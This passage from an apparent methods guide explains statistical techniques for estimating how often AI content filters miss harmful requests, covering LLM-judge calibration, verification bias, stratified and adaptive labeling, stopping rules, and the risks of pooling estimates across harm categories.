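where $S_Y^2$ is the variance of the human labels over all $N$ items and $\rho$ is their correlation with the converted scores. Multiplying the judge's scores by a constant or adding one doesn't change the squared correlation. A linear recalibration therefore brings no asymptotic gain over ordinary tuned PPI, however many other classes it draws on.

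A judge that outputs only yes or no has two possible scores, so any conversion of those scores can be written as a straight line. For conversion to help in large samples, the evaluator has to get a graded score from the judge, such as a probability that the monitor missed the leak. In small samples, converting yes-or-no outputs can help too. Suppose that in the other classes, a third of the sessions that the judge counts as misses are real misses, and almost none of the rest are. Using these fractions as the converted scores is the same as setting $\lambda$ to about 0.33, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the weight from six misses.

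The main experiment tested whether language models give different answers to questions about the 2024 US election when users mention their race or party. Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers to 186 questions under two such prompts. For 40 questions per task, five people rated how similar the two answers were in meaning, which took 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, GREPPI gave the narrowest intervals. Because people rated only some of the questions, nobody can check how often those intervals contained the true average.

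For that check, Emmenegger and colleagues treated GPT-5 mini's scores as the truth and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. GREPPI again had the smallest errors and narrowest intervals. But when they fitted $\lambda$ separately for each task on a small sample, every method's coverage got worse, because fitting the weight to a few labels leads to underestimating the remaining error. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 improved coverage and hardly increased GREPPI's error. An evaluator with 20 to 40 labels per class should also fix $\lambda$ at 1 and rely on the shared curve to keep a poor judge from adding noise.

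### When the labeled items contain no misses

Similarity ratings vary from question to question, whereas rare misses may not appear in a small sample at all. With a miss rate of 1%, 40 human-labeled items contain no misses 67% of the time. The covariance between human and judge labels is then zero, and so are the tuned weight, the estimate and its standard error. The interval therefore has zero width, as with the Wald formula. PAS has the same fault if it uses variances estimated from such a sample. It treats a class's own estimate as perfect when the variance is zero, so it does not shrink the estimate that most needs shrinking.

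With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the interval has some width, but all of it comes from the judge's scores, and the estimate can be negative. Chen, Lu and colleagues calculate intervals on the log-odds scale to keep them between 0 and 1, but an estimate of zero or less has no finite log-odds. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes a permutation test for comparing two systems when samples are too small for the normal approximation. The test assumes that the differences between the systems' scores are distributed symmetrically around their mean. That can be reasonable for translation quality, which the paper studies, but a single filter's errors, which are 0 for 99 items and 1 for the hundredth, are far from symmetric.

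The exact binomial bound on the human labels still works. With no misses in 40 items, the bound is 7.2%. The judge's labels can't lower it much, because the judge may have labeled some misses as catches. In the monitor example, the judge labels 97% of the sessions as catches. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% among those sessions takes 299 human-checked sessions without a miss, the same number as without a judge.

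### When the judge and the filter share a blind spot

A judge may miss the same items that the filter misses, especially if both models learned from similar data. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, trained a small content filter partly on harm categories that GPT-4.1 had assigned. An evaluator who then used GPT-4.1 to judge the filter's categories might count shared mistakes as correct.

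Suppose a filter misses 100 of 10,000 harmful requests, a miss rate of 1%. An automated judge recognizes 90% of all harmful requests but only 20% of the ones the filter misses, perhaps because both fail on the same coded slurs. The judge therefore finds 20 of the 100 misses. Dividing by the judge's overall sensitivity of 90% raises the count to about 22, which gives an estimated miss rate of 0.22%. This estimate is too low because the evaluator measured the judge's sensitivity mostly on requests that the filter catches, which are easier for the judge to recognize.

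PPI remains unbiased here because people who label a random sample can find misses that neither model catches. But only 0.8% of the requests are misses of this kind, so a sample of 100 has a 45% chance of containing none. To detect the problem, the evaluator has to measure the judge's sensitivity separately on misses that people have confirmed, and a good filter produces few of them.

### When people's labels are open to dispute

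All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Emmenegger and colleagues call such labels "ground truth" because they define what is being measured, but note that they contain noise. When errors are rare, this noise matters as much as the judge's. If 2 of 100 requests labeled harmful are really harmless, a perfect filter will pass both and seem to have a miss rate of 2%.

Zaratiana and colleagues inspected some of their filter's errors on five benchmarks and found many questionable labels. The apparent false alarms included "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", which the benchmark labels safe. The apparent misses included a question about how to "wipe out the competition" and a request for the driver's license number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character. Other misses were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labeled unsafe after reading the whole conversation,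 while the filter saw only the fragment. For one benchmark, every miss they examined was a personal account of an injury or of self-harm, and whether a filter should flag those depends on policy.

The filter's developers conclude that its true error rates are probably lower than the benchmarks indicate. Their examples are convincing but can't show how much lower, because the developers chose and judged the cases themselves and give no counts. They also looked only at disagreements between the filter and the labels. Correcting those labels can only reduce the number of errors counted against the filter, because a harmful request that both the filter and the label call safe is never reviewed. A fair correction needs people who don't know the filter's verdict to relabel a random sample of the agreements too.

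## Choose which items to label and when to stop

After deployment, human reviewers usually check only the items that a filter flags, so nobody counts the harmful items it passes. Checking a few passed items doesn't help if the analyst then treats all the reviewed items as one representative sample. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that people with a positive test result are more likely to get the definitive examination, which makes the test's detection rate and false alarm rate both look higher than they are. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

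### Weight a random sample of the passed items

Suppose a filter flags 5,000 items in a month and passes 1,000,000. Reviewers check every flagged item and find that 4,000 are harmful. One in 1,000 passed items is harmful. The reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 passed items and find 10 harmful ones.

| | Flagged, harmful | Flagged, harmless | Passed, harmful | Passed, harmless | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
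|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 80% | 0.1% |
| Reviewed items, raw | 4,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 99.8% | 9.1% |
| Reviewed items, weighted | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 80% | 0.1% |

The miss rate computed from the raw counts is 0.25%, but the true rate is 20%. Weighting each reviewed item by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this. Every flagged item was certain to be selected, so it counts once, while passed items had a 1 in 100 chance, so each one in the sample counts 100 times.

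Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, work out this design for algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. If reviewers confirm $a$ harmful items among the flagged ones and find $c$ misses in a random sample of $m$ out of $N$ passed items, the estimated miss rate is

$$\frac{wc}{a+wc},\qquad w=\frac Nm.$$

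Its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{a}{(a+wc)^2}\;N\sqrt{\Bigl(1-\frac mN\Bigr)\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m-1}},\qquad \hat p=\frac cm.$$

In the example, this is 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval calculated on the log-odds scale runs from 12% to 32%. The upper limit is almost three times the lower, despite the 10,000 labels on passed traffic, because only the 10 misses carry much information about the miss rate.

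The method requires knowing how likely each passed item was to be selected. User-reported posts don't qualify, because nobody knows how likely a user was to report each miss.

### The danger of one heavily weighted miss

Ten misses across all kinds of harm leave very few for any one class. Suppose a class accounts for a tenth of the harmful items, with 400 caught and 100 missed. The random sample will contain one of those 100 misses on average, and each one it contains adds 100 to the estimated number missed.

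| Misses of this class in the sample | Chance | Estimated miss rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% | 0–48% |
| 1 | 37% | 20% | 0.7–58% |
| 2 | 18% | 33% | 6–64% |
| 3 | 6% | 43% | 14–69% |

The true rate is 20%, but the estimate is 0%, 20% or 33% depending on a single item. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same instability in medical screening. In one published study of a cervical cancer test, the corrected sensitivity was 100%. Only 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination, which revealed no false negatives. One false negative would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

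When there are no misses, the standard error formula gives zero, as the Wald formula does. In that case, Tang and colleagues use an exact upper limit on the number of misses among the passed items, which gives the 48% limit in the first row of the table.

Labeling mistakes also get the large weight. If reviewers wrongly call one in 1,000 harmless items harmful, they will report about 10 false misses in the sample of 10,000, and the estimated number of misses will double. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes very little time because there are so few.

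### Sample more where misses are likely

Most filters give each item a score, and harmful items that they pass often have scores just below the threshold. In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the passed items into groups, or strata, by score and draws a separate random sample from each. The estimated number of misses is $\sum_h N_h\hat p_h$, where $N_h$ is the number of items in stratum $h$ and $\hat p_h$ the share of misses in its sample. For a total of $n$ labels, the allocation with the smallest variance is

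$$n_h=n\,\frac{N_h\sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k\sigma_k},\qquad \sigma_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

A stratum gets more labels if it is large or its items are hard to predict. Here is the allocation of 10,000 labels if 60% of the misses in the example have scores near the threshold.

| Score | Passed items | Misses | Labels | Misses expected in the sample | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 600 | 1,393 | 84 | 7 |
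| Middle | 90,000 | 300 | 3,043 | 10 | 30 |
| Low | 900,000 | 100 | 5,564 | 0.6 | 162 |

The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 314 to 168. A simple random sample would need about 3.5 times as many labels to be as precise.

A miss in the low stratum still carries a heavy weight, and each one in the sample adds 162 to the estimate. The sample has a 54% chance of containing none. In that case, the estimate leaves out a tenth of all the misses, and the calculated standard error drops to about 110 because a stratum without observed misses appears to have no variance. This stratum actually contributes more than half of the true variance, so an exact upper limit on its misses is again safer than an estimate of zero.

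Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose that social media platforms use stratified sampling to meet an EU reporting duty. They calculate that if one in 1,000 passed items is a miss, a platform would need to label about 96,000 randomly chosen items to estimate that share to within 20% of its value. Strata like those above would reduce this to about 28,000.

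The formula requires the miss rates that the evaluator is trying to estimate. Wei and colleagues therefore label 50 items in each stratum as a pilot, add one imaginary miss and one imaginary non-miss to each stratum so that none seems perfectly predictable, and use the resulting rates to allocate the remaining labels. They tested this on 1.7 million news comments that people had already rated for toxicity. Of the comments that a simple keyword filter passed, 4.1% were toxic. Estimating that share to within 20% took 2,247 labels when comments were chosen at random, and 940 when they were divided into eight strata based on a separate language model's scores. With perfect knowledge of the best strata and allocation, 353 would have been enough. On six Reddit forums, where the scoring model had been trained on a different forum, the method saved 15% to 42% of the labels.

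A poor scoring model makes the strata less useful but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still label a random sample from each stratum. The gain disappears if the filter's misses are unrelated to its score. For example, a filter that has never learned a coded slur may give it the lowest score. To avoid wasted effort, Tang and colleagues switch to unequal sampling only if they project from the pilot that it will reduce variance by more than about 9%. In their simulations, the switch helped when the misses were concentrated in certain strata and did little otherwise.

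The best allocation for the overall miss rate can also be bad for a single class. *More with Less* (Tam, 2026) shows this with a simulated labor survey of ten regions. A sample of 68,697 people, allocated by the formula above, estimated unemployment with a relative standard error of 2.9% nationally but 13.5% in the worst region, where the target was 8%. *Bethel allocation*, which searches for the smallest sample that meets every target, needed 91,308 people. A hierarchical Bayesian model met the targets with a fifth of that sample in most simulated surveys, though the simulated population closely matched the model's assumptions. An evaluator who needs a separate estimate for each harm category should likewise set a target for each one before allocating labels.

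### Let earlier results choose the next class

Sometimes the evaluator mainly wants to find the worst class. Labeling equal numbers from every class wastes effort on the ones that are clearly fine. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, choose each item in light of the results so far, using a method called *Thompson sampling*:

1. Give each class's accuracy a beta prior. Ji and colleagues center it on the classifier's average confidence for that class and give it the weight of two items.
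2. Draw one random accuracy from each class's current distribution.
3. Pick the class with the lowest draw.
4. Label a random item from that class.
5. Update that class's beta distribution with the result, and return to step 2.

The random draws keep the method from dropping a class too early. Suppose one class has 10 errors in 100 items and another has none in 5. With flat priors, the second class has the lower drawn accuracy 51% of the time, because five items without an error are weak evidence of high accuracy. Once the second class has no errors in 30 items, its drawn accuracy is lower only 5% of the time, and nearly all further labels go to the first class.

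The table shows the share of the test set that Ji and colleagues had to label before they could reliably identify the least accurate class. Both columns use the same priors.

| Dataset | Classes | Random sampling | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 100 | 83.4% | 24.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 20 | 55.4% | 16.9% |
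| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 89.8% | 82.8% |

The gains are large with many classes, but small or negative for the two datasets with about as many classes as a harm taxonomy. On DBpedia, however, Thompson sampling reduced the share of labels needed to find the three least accurate classes from 90% to 57%.

These classes are *predicted* classes, so the accuracy for each one is a precision. Applied to a deployed filter, the method would find the category whose flags are most often false or misfiled, but it would not sample any missed items. To find the category with the highest miss rate, an evaluator needs items already known to be harmful in each category, and can then use the method to choose which category to test next.

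When the goal was to estimate every class's accuracy, adaptive sampling improved only slightly on random sampling with the same prior. To minimize the total squared error over equally common classes, the number of labels for each class should be proportional to $\sqrt{\theta_k(1-\theta_k)}$. A class with a miss rate of 15% would then get 3.6 times as many labels as one with a rate of 1%. This gives too few labels to a class such as CBRN if its miss rate is low and the evaluator needs a tight upper bound on it, so such a class should have a fixed minimum number of labels.

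Adaptive sampling also biases the raw error rates. If a class's early labels happen to overstate its error rate, the class gets more labels, which correct the estimate, but if they understate it, the class gets few more and the estimate stays too low. Adaptive sampling can therefore show where the classifier is weak, but the observed error rates of the classes it samples least are too low on average.

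### Choose which prompts to run again

The same idea can reduce the number of times an evaluator runs a language model whose answers vary between runs. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep a beta posterior for each prompt in a benchmark instead of for each class. They estimate how many prompts have a success probability above some threshold, such as 95%. At each step, they run the prompt they expect to reduce the variance of this count the most.

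Compared with running every prompt equally often, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on two benchmarks for AI agents and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares the answers of two models. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, it did not reduce the number of runs at a threshold of 95%. The model refused most requests nearly every time, and confirming that each refusal rate exceeds 95% takes many runs in any order. At thresholds of 80% or less, the method needed 54% to 84% fewer runs.

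The method helped least when success rates were very high, which is often what a safety evaluator wants to confirm. It also treats the prompts as fixed, so its results apply only to the benchmark.

### Stop when the interval is narrow enough

An evaluator can decide when to stop instead of choosing what to label next. Pilditch's software, optstop, fits the logit-normal model described earlier to the results so far. It stops testing a group of items once the credible interval for the group's average success rate is narrower than a set width. It uses a 97% interval by default, and the experiments used a width of 5 percentage points. A similar rule ends the repeated runs of a single item. The software can also stop before the interval reaches the set width if the interval has practically stopped shrinking.

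Pilditch tested the rule in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten runs per item. He completed all the runs and then checked where the rule would have stopped. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs overall, and 59% to 84% for yes-or-no scores. The score at the stopping point differed from the full score by 0.6 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that ten runs of every item were unnecessary in these settings, but it doesn't show that the early score or the full score was close to the true rate for new items.

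A short test may not contain any rare events, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. The interval then has to be narrower than one percentage point. The main experiment never triggered this safeguard because its lowest success rate was about 5%.

A separate simulation did trigger the safeguard, with 2,000 trials and a success rate of 0.65% in the generated data. Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With it, the software stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But this simulation applied the safeguard to all estimates below 10%. Under the default limit of 1%, the 2.7% estimate would not have triggered it, and the test would still have ended after 120 trials.

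A simplified calculation for a single class shows the same gap. With a flat prior, the 97% interval becomes narrower than five points after 68 items without a miss. The estimated miss rate is then 1.4%, which is too high to trigger the safeguard. A filter with a true miss rate of 2% would get through 68 items without a miss 25% of the time. Under the fivefold rule, the test would continue until 348 items had passed without a miss. An evaluator of a good filter should therefore raise the limit for the safeguard or require a much narrower interval from the start. The software also has to count a miss as a "success", because the safeguard applies only to rates near zero. If a correct detection counts as the success, the safeguard won't apply to a filter that is right 99% of the time.

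Early stopping also requires the items to be in random order. In *BELLS-O*, Qwen3Guard missed handwritten requests far more often than requests from existing datasets. A test that began with the existing datasets might stop before reaching the harder, handwritten requests. The evaluation framework that optstop works with can shuffle the items, but doesn't by default.

### What repeated looks do to an interval

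An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. Suppose a class has a true miss rate of exactly 3%. An evaluator labels 100 items at a time, up to 500, and calculates the exact one-sided 95% upper bound after each batch. As soon as the bound falls below 3%, the evaluator stops and reports a miss rate below 3%. The bound is below 3% when there are no misses in 100 items, at most one in 200, three in 300, six in 400 or eight in 500.

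At any single look, the chance of this false announcement is at most 5%. Over the five looks, it is 9.8%, because each look is another opportunity to make the announcement by luck. With no limit on the number of looks, it would approach 100%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the planned looks. With five looks, the evaluator uses a 99% bound each time and needs at least 152 clean items to succeed, instead of 99.

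A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule if the prior is fixed. Three misses in 300 items have the same likelihood whether the evaluator planned 300 items or stopped there because the result looked good. Pilditch relies on this principle for his stopping rule, and Kher and colleagues rely on a similar one for choosing prompts. Pilditch's principle doesn't strictly cover the part of optstop that handles single items, because the prior used there depends on the data. He argues that this prior has little influence by the time an item meets the stopping rule.

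But an unchanged posterior doesn't protect against the false announcements in the example. With a flat prior, the 95% credible bound falls below 3% at the same counts as the exact bound, so an evaluator who uses it also makes a false announcement 9.8% of the time when the true miss rate is 3%. Like the coverage of credible intervals, the Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the prior. If true miss rates followed the prior, at most 5% of announcements would be false, however often the evaluator looked.

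An evaluator can avoid the dispute by using adaptive labeling only to find the class that looks worst, then estimating that class's error rate from a fresh random sample whose size was fixed beforehand. The interval computed from that sample has the usual coverage guarantee.

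## Check whether pooling has misled

Pooling makes a class look safer than it is when the class has few labeled items and a true miss rate far above the others. Suppose a twelfth harm category has a true miss rate of 30%, and the filter misses 3 of its 10 test items. With the prior fitted to the eleven *BELLS-O* categories, Beta(1.03, 19.3), the posterior is Beta(4.03, 26.3). The estimate is 13.3%, and the 95% credible interval, 3.9% to 27%, is entirely below the true rate. The exact interval from the 10 items alone, 6.7% to 65%, is much wider but contains the true rate.

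The sample's miss rate of 3 in 10 equals the true rate, so sampling error doesn't explain why the pooled interval excludes it. The pooled interval ends below 30% whenever the filter misses three or fewer of the 10 items, which happens 65% of the time.

Defenders of pooling reply that it lowers the total error over all classes, and that classes like this one are rare. Under the fitted prior, only about one class in 900 has a miss rate above 30%. Even for this class, pooling raises the typical error only from 14.5 to 17.4 percentage points. But the pooled estimate is too low unless the filter misses at least nine of the 10 items, whereas the class's own observed rate is too high about as often as it is too low.

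The reply is enough for someone who wants to predict total misses or decide which categories need more training data, but not for someone who has to approve the filter for one particular category, or who considers a miss in one category far more harmful than in another. It also fails when attackers can look for the weakest category and concentrate on it, because the average over categories is then a poor guide to what gets through. Cancer researchers have a similar problem in *basket trials*, which test one drug on several types of cancer at once. Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020) warn in *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* that borrowing data across cancer types tends to increase the rate of false positives, in which a useless drug appears to work.

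### What exchangeability assumes

Pooling towards a common mean treats the classes as exchangeable. This assumes that the class names give no advance indication of which miss rates are high, though the rates themselves may differ. *BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6* works through a textbook problem about the divorce rates of eight American states, including Utah and Nevada. Someone who knows the list of states, but not which rate belongs to which, can treat the eight rates as exchangeable, even while expecting one of them to be extreme. Once each rate is labelled with its state, that person has a reason to expect a high rate for Nevada, and the assumption fails.

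An evaluator of a content filter nearly always knows the names of the classes, and several kinds of knowledge can break exchangeability:

- **Language.** A filter trained mostly on English will probably miss more in other languages.
- **Severity.** Developers tend to work hardest on the most dangerous content, so a low miss rate for CBRN is no surprise and says little about plagiarism.
- **Adversarial intent.** People who want malware may reword a request until it passes, while people who post insults often don't try to evade the filter.
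- **Training data.** A category that the developers added recently, with few examples, will probably have a higher miss rate than the older ones.

The last of these is especially a problem because a class with little training data often has few test items too. Pooling then has the strongest effect on the classes most likely to be worse than average.

Exchangeability is doubtful even for the eleven original categories, because the other filters' results suggest in advance that Qwen3Guard will miss more hate speech than CBRN requests. Pooling did little harm to these categories' estimates only because each category has 100 items of its own.

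### Compare the estimates side by side

The simplest check is to print the pooled and unpooled results next to each other. For eleven of the twelve categories, pooling moves the estimate by no more than 1.7 percentage points. For the twelfth, it lowers the estimate from 30% to 13.3% and the upper limit from 65% to 27%. The prior counts as much as 20 items and this category has only 10, so two thirds of the weight in its estimate comes from other categories.

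Differences in percentage points can be hard to judge, so it helps to express them in standard errors. On the arcsine scale described earlier, pooling moves the twelfth category's estimate by 1.3 standard errors and the hate speech estimate by 0.5. Pooling is supposed to correct unlucky samples, so a large move doesn't prove that the pooled estimate is wrong. The warning sign is a conclusion that holds only with pooling, such as "the miss rate is below 30%". The evaluator then has to defend the assumption that the class resembles the others.

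### Generate new counts from the model

A *predictive check* tests whether the model can produce data like the real data. The evaluator draws eleven new miss rates from the fitted prior, simulates the number of misses in 100 items at each rate, and repeats this many times. The table shows how often the simulated counts are at least as extreme as the real ones.

| Feature of the real counts | Complete pooling | Fitted beta prior |
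|---|---|---|
| At least 15 misses in the worst class | 0.2% | 50% |
| At least two classes with no misses | 0.2% | 52% |

Complete pooling clearly fails, and the beta prior passes. The evaluator has to draw the new miss rates from the prior. Drawing them from each class's own posterior would make the simulated counts resemble the real ones almost automatically, because each posterior is already fitted to its class's data.

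The beta prior can fail too. Suppose ten classes had one miss each in 100 items and the eleventh had 30. The method of moments would give $a+b=3.8$, and the fitted prior would predict about seven classes with no misses, when there are none. The one extreme class makes the prior so wide that the estimates for the other ten gain little from pooling. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) describes the same problem for James–Stein estimates, which lose much of their overall advantage when some cases are exceptional.

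### Leave out one class and predict it

The check above fits the prior to every class, including the one being checked. To avoid this, the evaluator can remove one class, refit the prior to the rest, and calculate how likely the removed class's count is. Refitting to the ten categories other than hate speech gives a prior with a mean of 4.1% and $a+b=26$. Under that prior, a new class has a 3.2% chance of 15 or more misses in 100 items.

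With eleven classes to test, the chance that at least one would look this extreme is roughly 30%, so this result is not suspicious. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by eleven gives a stricter threshold of 0.45%, and hate speech would need about 23 misses to cross it.

The check is much weaker for a small class. For the twelfth category in the example, the prior fitted to the other eleven gives a 3.3% chance of three or more misses in 10 items, which is also unremarkable among twelve classes. The filter would have to miss at least five of the 10 to cross the corrected threshold, and with a true miss rate of 30%, that happens only 15% of the time. A small class that passes this check may still be very different from the others.

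### Vary the prior on the spread

The eleven categories are compatible with any value of $a+b$ from about 5 to 45. With the prior mean held at 5.1%, raising $a+b$ across this range lowers the estimate for the twelfth category from 21.7% to 9.6%, and the upper limit of its interval from about 45% to 19%. When plausible priors lead to such different conclusions, the evaluator should report the range or label more items. In a hierarchical model, the evaluator can do the same check by refitting with a different prior on $\tau$.

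The GALLIUM clinical trial shows how much can depend on this choice. It compared two treatments in 1,202 patients with follicular lymphoma, a blood cancer. The overall hazard ratio was 0.66, where values below 1 favor the new treatment. For low-risk patients, who had only 40 relapses or deaths, the unpooled estimate was 1.17, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.19. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* reanalyzed the trial using two kinds of model, each with three priors. The six pooled estimates for these patients ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, so they all suggest benefit, although the unpooled estimate weakly suggests harm. Nobody knows which is right, but a reader who saw only one pooled estimate would not know about the conflict.

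*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of variation part of the method. Its framework, HIP-LLM, uses a beta prior for the success rates within a domain such as coding. The prior's mean and strength have distributions of their own, with four parameters in total. The assessor gives an interval for each parameter instead of a single number. The software then calculates the posterior for many combinations of values from these intervals, 160 per domain in the main experiments, and reports the lowest and highest results.

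A coin example illustrates the idea. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10, and the prior is Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ with both parameters anywhere between 1 and 3. The posterior mean is

$$\frac{3+\alpha}{10+\alpha+\beta},$$

which runs from 29% (for $\alpha=1$, $\beta=3$) to 43% (for $\alpha=3$, $\beta=1$). The paper gives a range of 31% to 38%, which is too narrow.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also simulated a system with a true success rate of 58.6%, tested on four subdomains with 100 to 1,000 items each. When the assessor knew how often each kind of task occurs in use, HIP-LLM's posterior medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. Its widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%, compared with 54.6% to 60.1% for HiBayES. The prior has little effect with this many items, so the experiment provides little evidence about classes with only 10 or 20 items.

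A set of priors also protects only against the possibilities it includes. For the twelfth category, a set with $a+b$ between 5 and 45 gives a highest upper limit of about 45%, which is above the true rate. If the evaluator had been confident that $a+b$ was at least 20, the highest upper limit would have been about 27%, which is below the true rate.

### Simulate coverage for each class

The last check is to choose true miss rates, generate counts from them, and record separately for each class how often its interval contains the true rate. The *Rgbp* routine described earlier draws its true rates from the fitted prior, which rarely produces a class with a miss rate of 30%, so the evaluator has to include one deliberately.

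The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, calculated directly from the binomial distribution with the fitted prior held fixed. A full simulation would refit the prior to each simulated dataset.

| True miss rate | Exact interval, 10 items | Pooled, 10 items | Pooled, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 5% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 10% | 98.7% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 30% | 98.9% | 35% | 84% |

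For ordinary classes, the pooled intervals are as reliable as the exact ones and much narrower. In the bottom row, the pooled interval for the outlying class misses the true rate about three times as often as it should, even with 100 items.

### What clinical simulations found

Medical statisticians have run this check on a larger scale, because drug companies routinely report how well a treatment worked in subgroups defined by age, region or disease severity. In *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 trials in each of six scenarios. The trials were modeled on GALLIUM, and each had 1,000 patients, 247 events and 25 overlapping subgroups. Their preferred method uses a *horseshoe prior*, which pulls small differences strongly towards zero but has heavy tails, so a few large differences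 can remain large.

Across all subgroups, pooling reduced the typical error by 10% to 41%, depending on the scenario. Wolbers and colleagues then divided the cases into two groups. In 29 cases, the subgroup's true hazard ratio differed from the overall one by roughly 10% or more, and in the other 121 it differed by less.

| | 121 similar subgroups | 29 differing subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, no pooling | 0.22 | 0.24 |
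| Typical error, pooled | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Average bias, pooled | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Average coverage, pooled | 96% | 89% |
| Lowest coverage, pooled | 93% | 78% |

Nearly all the benefit of pooling went to the subgroups that were like the rest. The subgroups that differed had about the same typical error as without pooling, but their estimates became biased and their intervals less reliable. Errors and biases are measured on the logarithmic scale. In one scenario, adding variables to the model also added more ordinary subgroups, and this increased the bias for the one subgroup that differed. Splitting easy harm categories into many subcategories could likewise increase the bias for a hard category.

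*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* repeated four of the scenarios with more models and priors. In the most relevant one, the treatment had no effect in one subgroup, which contained 30% of the patients, and helped everyone else. Coverage for that subgroup was 95% without pooling, 73% to 93% with partial pooling, and 15% with complete pooling. The worst partial-pooling model had a bias of −0.24, which makes an ineffective treatment appear to reduce the risk by about a fifth. The subgroup had about 300 patients, and a smaller one would normally be pulled further toward the overall effect.

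In the same simulations, the partially pooled estimates correctly ranked this subgroup as the worst in 63% to 67% of trials, compared with 51% for the unpooled ones. So pooling made the subgroup where the treatment failed easier to find, but made the failure look less serious. For a filter, this suggests using pooled estimates to decide which category to investigate, and that category's own data to decide whether its miss rate is acceptable.

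### Limit the damage

If the evaluator knows why some classes should differ, the most direct remedy is to pool those classes separately. HIP-LLM shares information among subdomains such as Python and C++ but not between coding and law, because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues think the two rely on different skills and training data. The clinical simulations give some support for narrower pooling. Models that pooled only across the levels of one variable had 82% to 93% coverage for the subgroup that didn't benefit, compared with 73% to 81% for models that pooled across all 25 subgroups. But a group of three or four classes provides very little information about the spread of its error rates.

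Letting the data choose the groups is riskier. *Overlapping Indices for Dynamic Information Borrowing in Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2023) proposes borrowing only among similar subgroups. In its simulated trials, each of 10 subgroups has 15 patients and a true response rate of 10%, 25% or 50%. With so few patients, a subgroup with a 25% rate has no more responses than one with a 10% rate in about 19% of comparisons, so some subgroups are likely to be put in the wrong group.

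A *mixture prior* allows for an outlier without naming it in advance. In the EXNEX model, each class has some probability of belonging with the others and some probability of being on its own. *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (2019) includes a version with equal probabilities in its comparison of methods. For the twelfth category, the evaluator can combine the fitted beta prior with a flat prior:

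1. The fitted prior gives a 2.4% chance of exactly 3 misses in 10, and the flat prior gives 9.1%.
2. If the class has a 10% prior probability of being different, the posterior probability is $0.1\times9.1/(0.1\times9.1+0.9\times2.4)$, or about 29%.
3. The estimate is the average of the two posterior means, 13.3% and 33.3%, weighted by 71% and 29%.

| Method | Estimate for 3 of 10 | Upper end of 95% interval |
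|---|---|---|
| Fitted beta prior | 13.3% | 27% |
| Mixture, 10% chance of being different | 19% | 52% |
| Mixture, 50% chance of being different | 29% | 60% |
| No pooling | 30% | 65% |

The 10% mixture hardly changes the result for CBRN, because no misses in 100 items fits the common prior much better than the flat one. But a mixture only helps if the data show that a class differs from the others. If the true miss rate is 30%, then 12% of the time the filter will miss exactly one of 10 items. That count is more likely under the common prior, so the class stays almost fully pooled. A heavy-tailed prior has the same limitation. In the clinical simulations, the horseshoe prior did somewhat better than a normal prior for the subgroup that didn't benefit, but its coverage there was at most 81%.

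Efron and Morris proposed a more mechanical safeguard, a limit on how far pooling may move any single estimate. They point out that with $K$ quantities, the James–Stein method can make one quantity's expected squared error as much as $K/4$ times that of its raw estimate. In their baseball data, a limit of 0.68 standard errors lowered the largest possible error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, and kept 80% of the total reduction in error from pooling.

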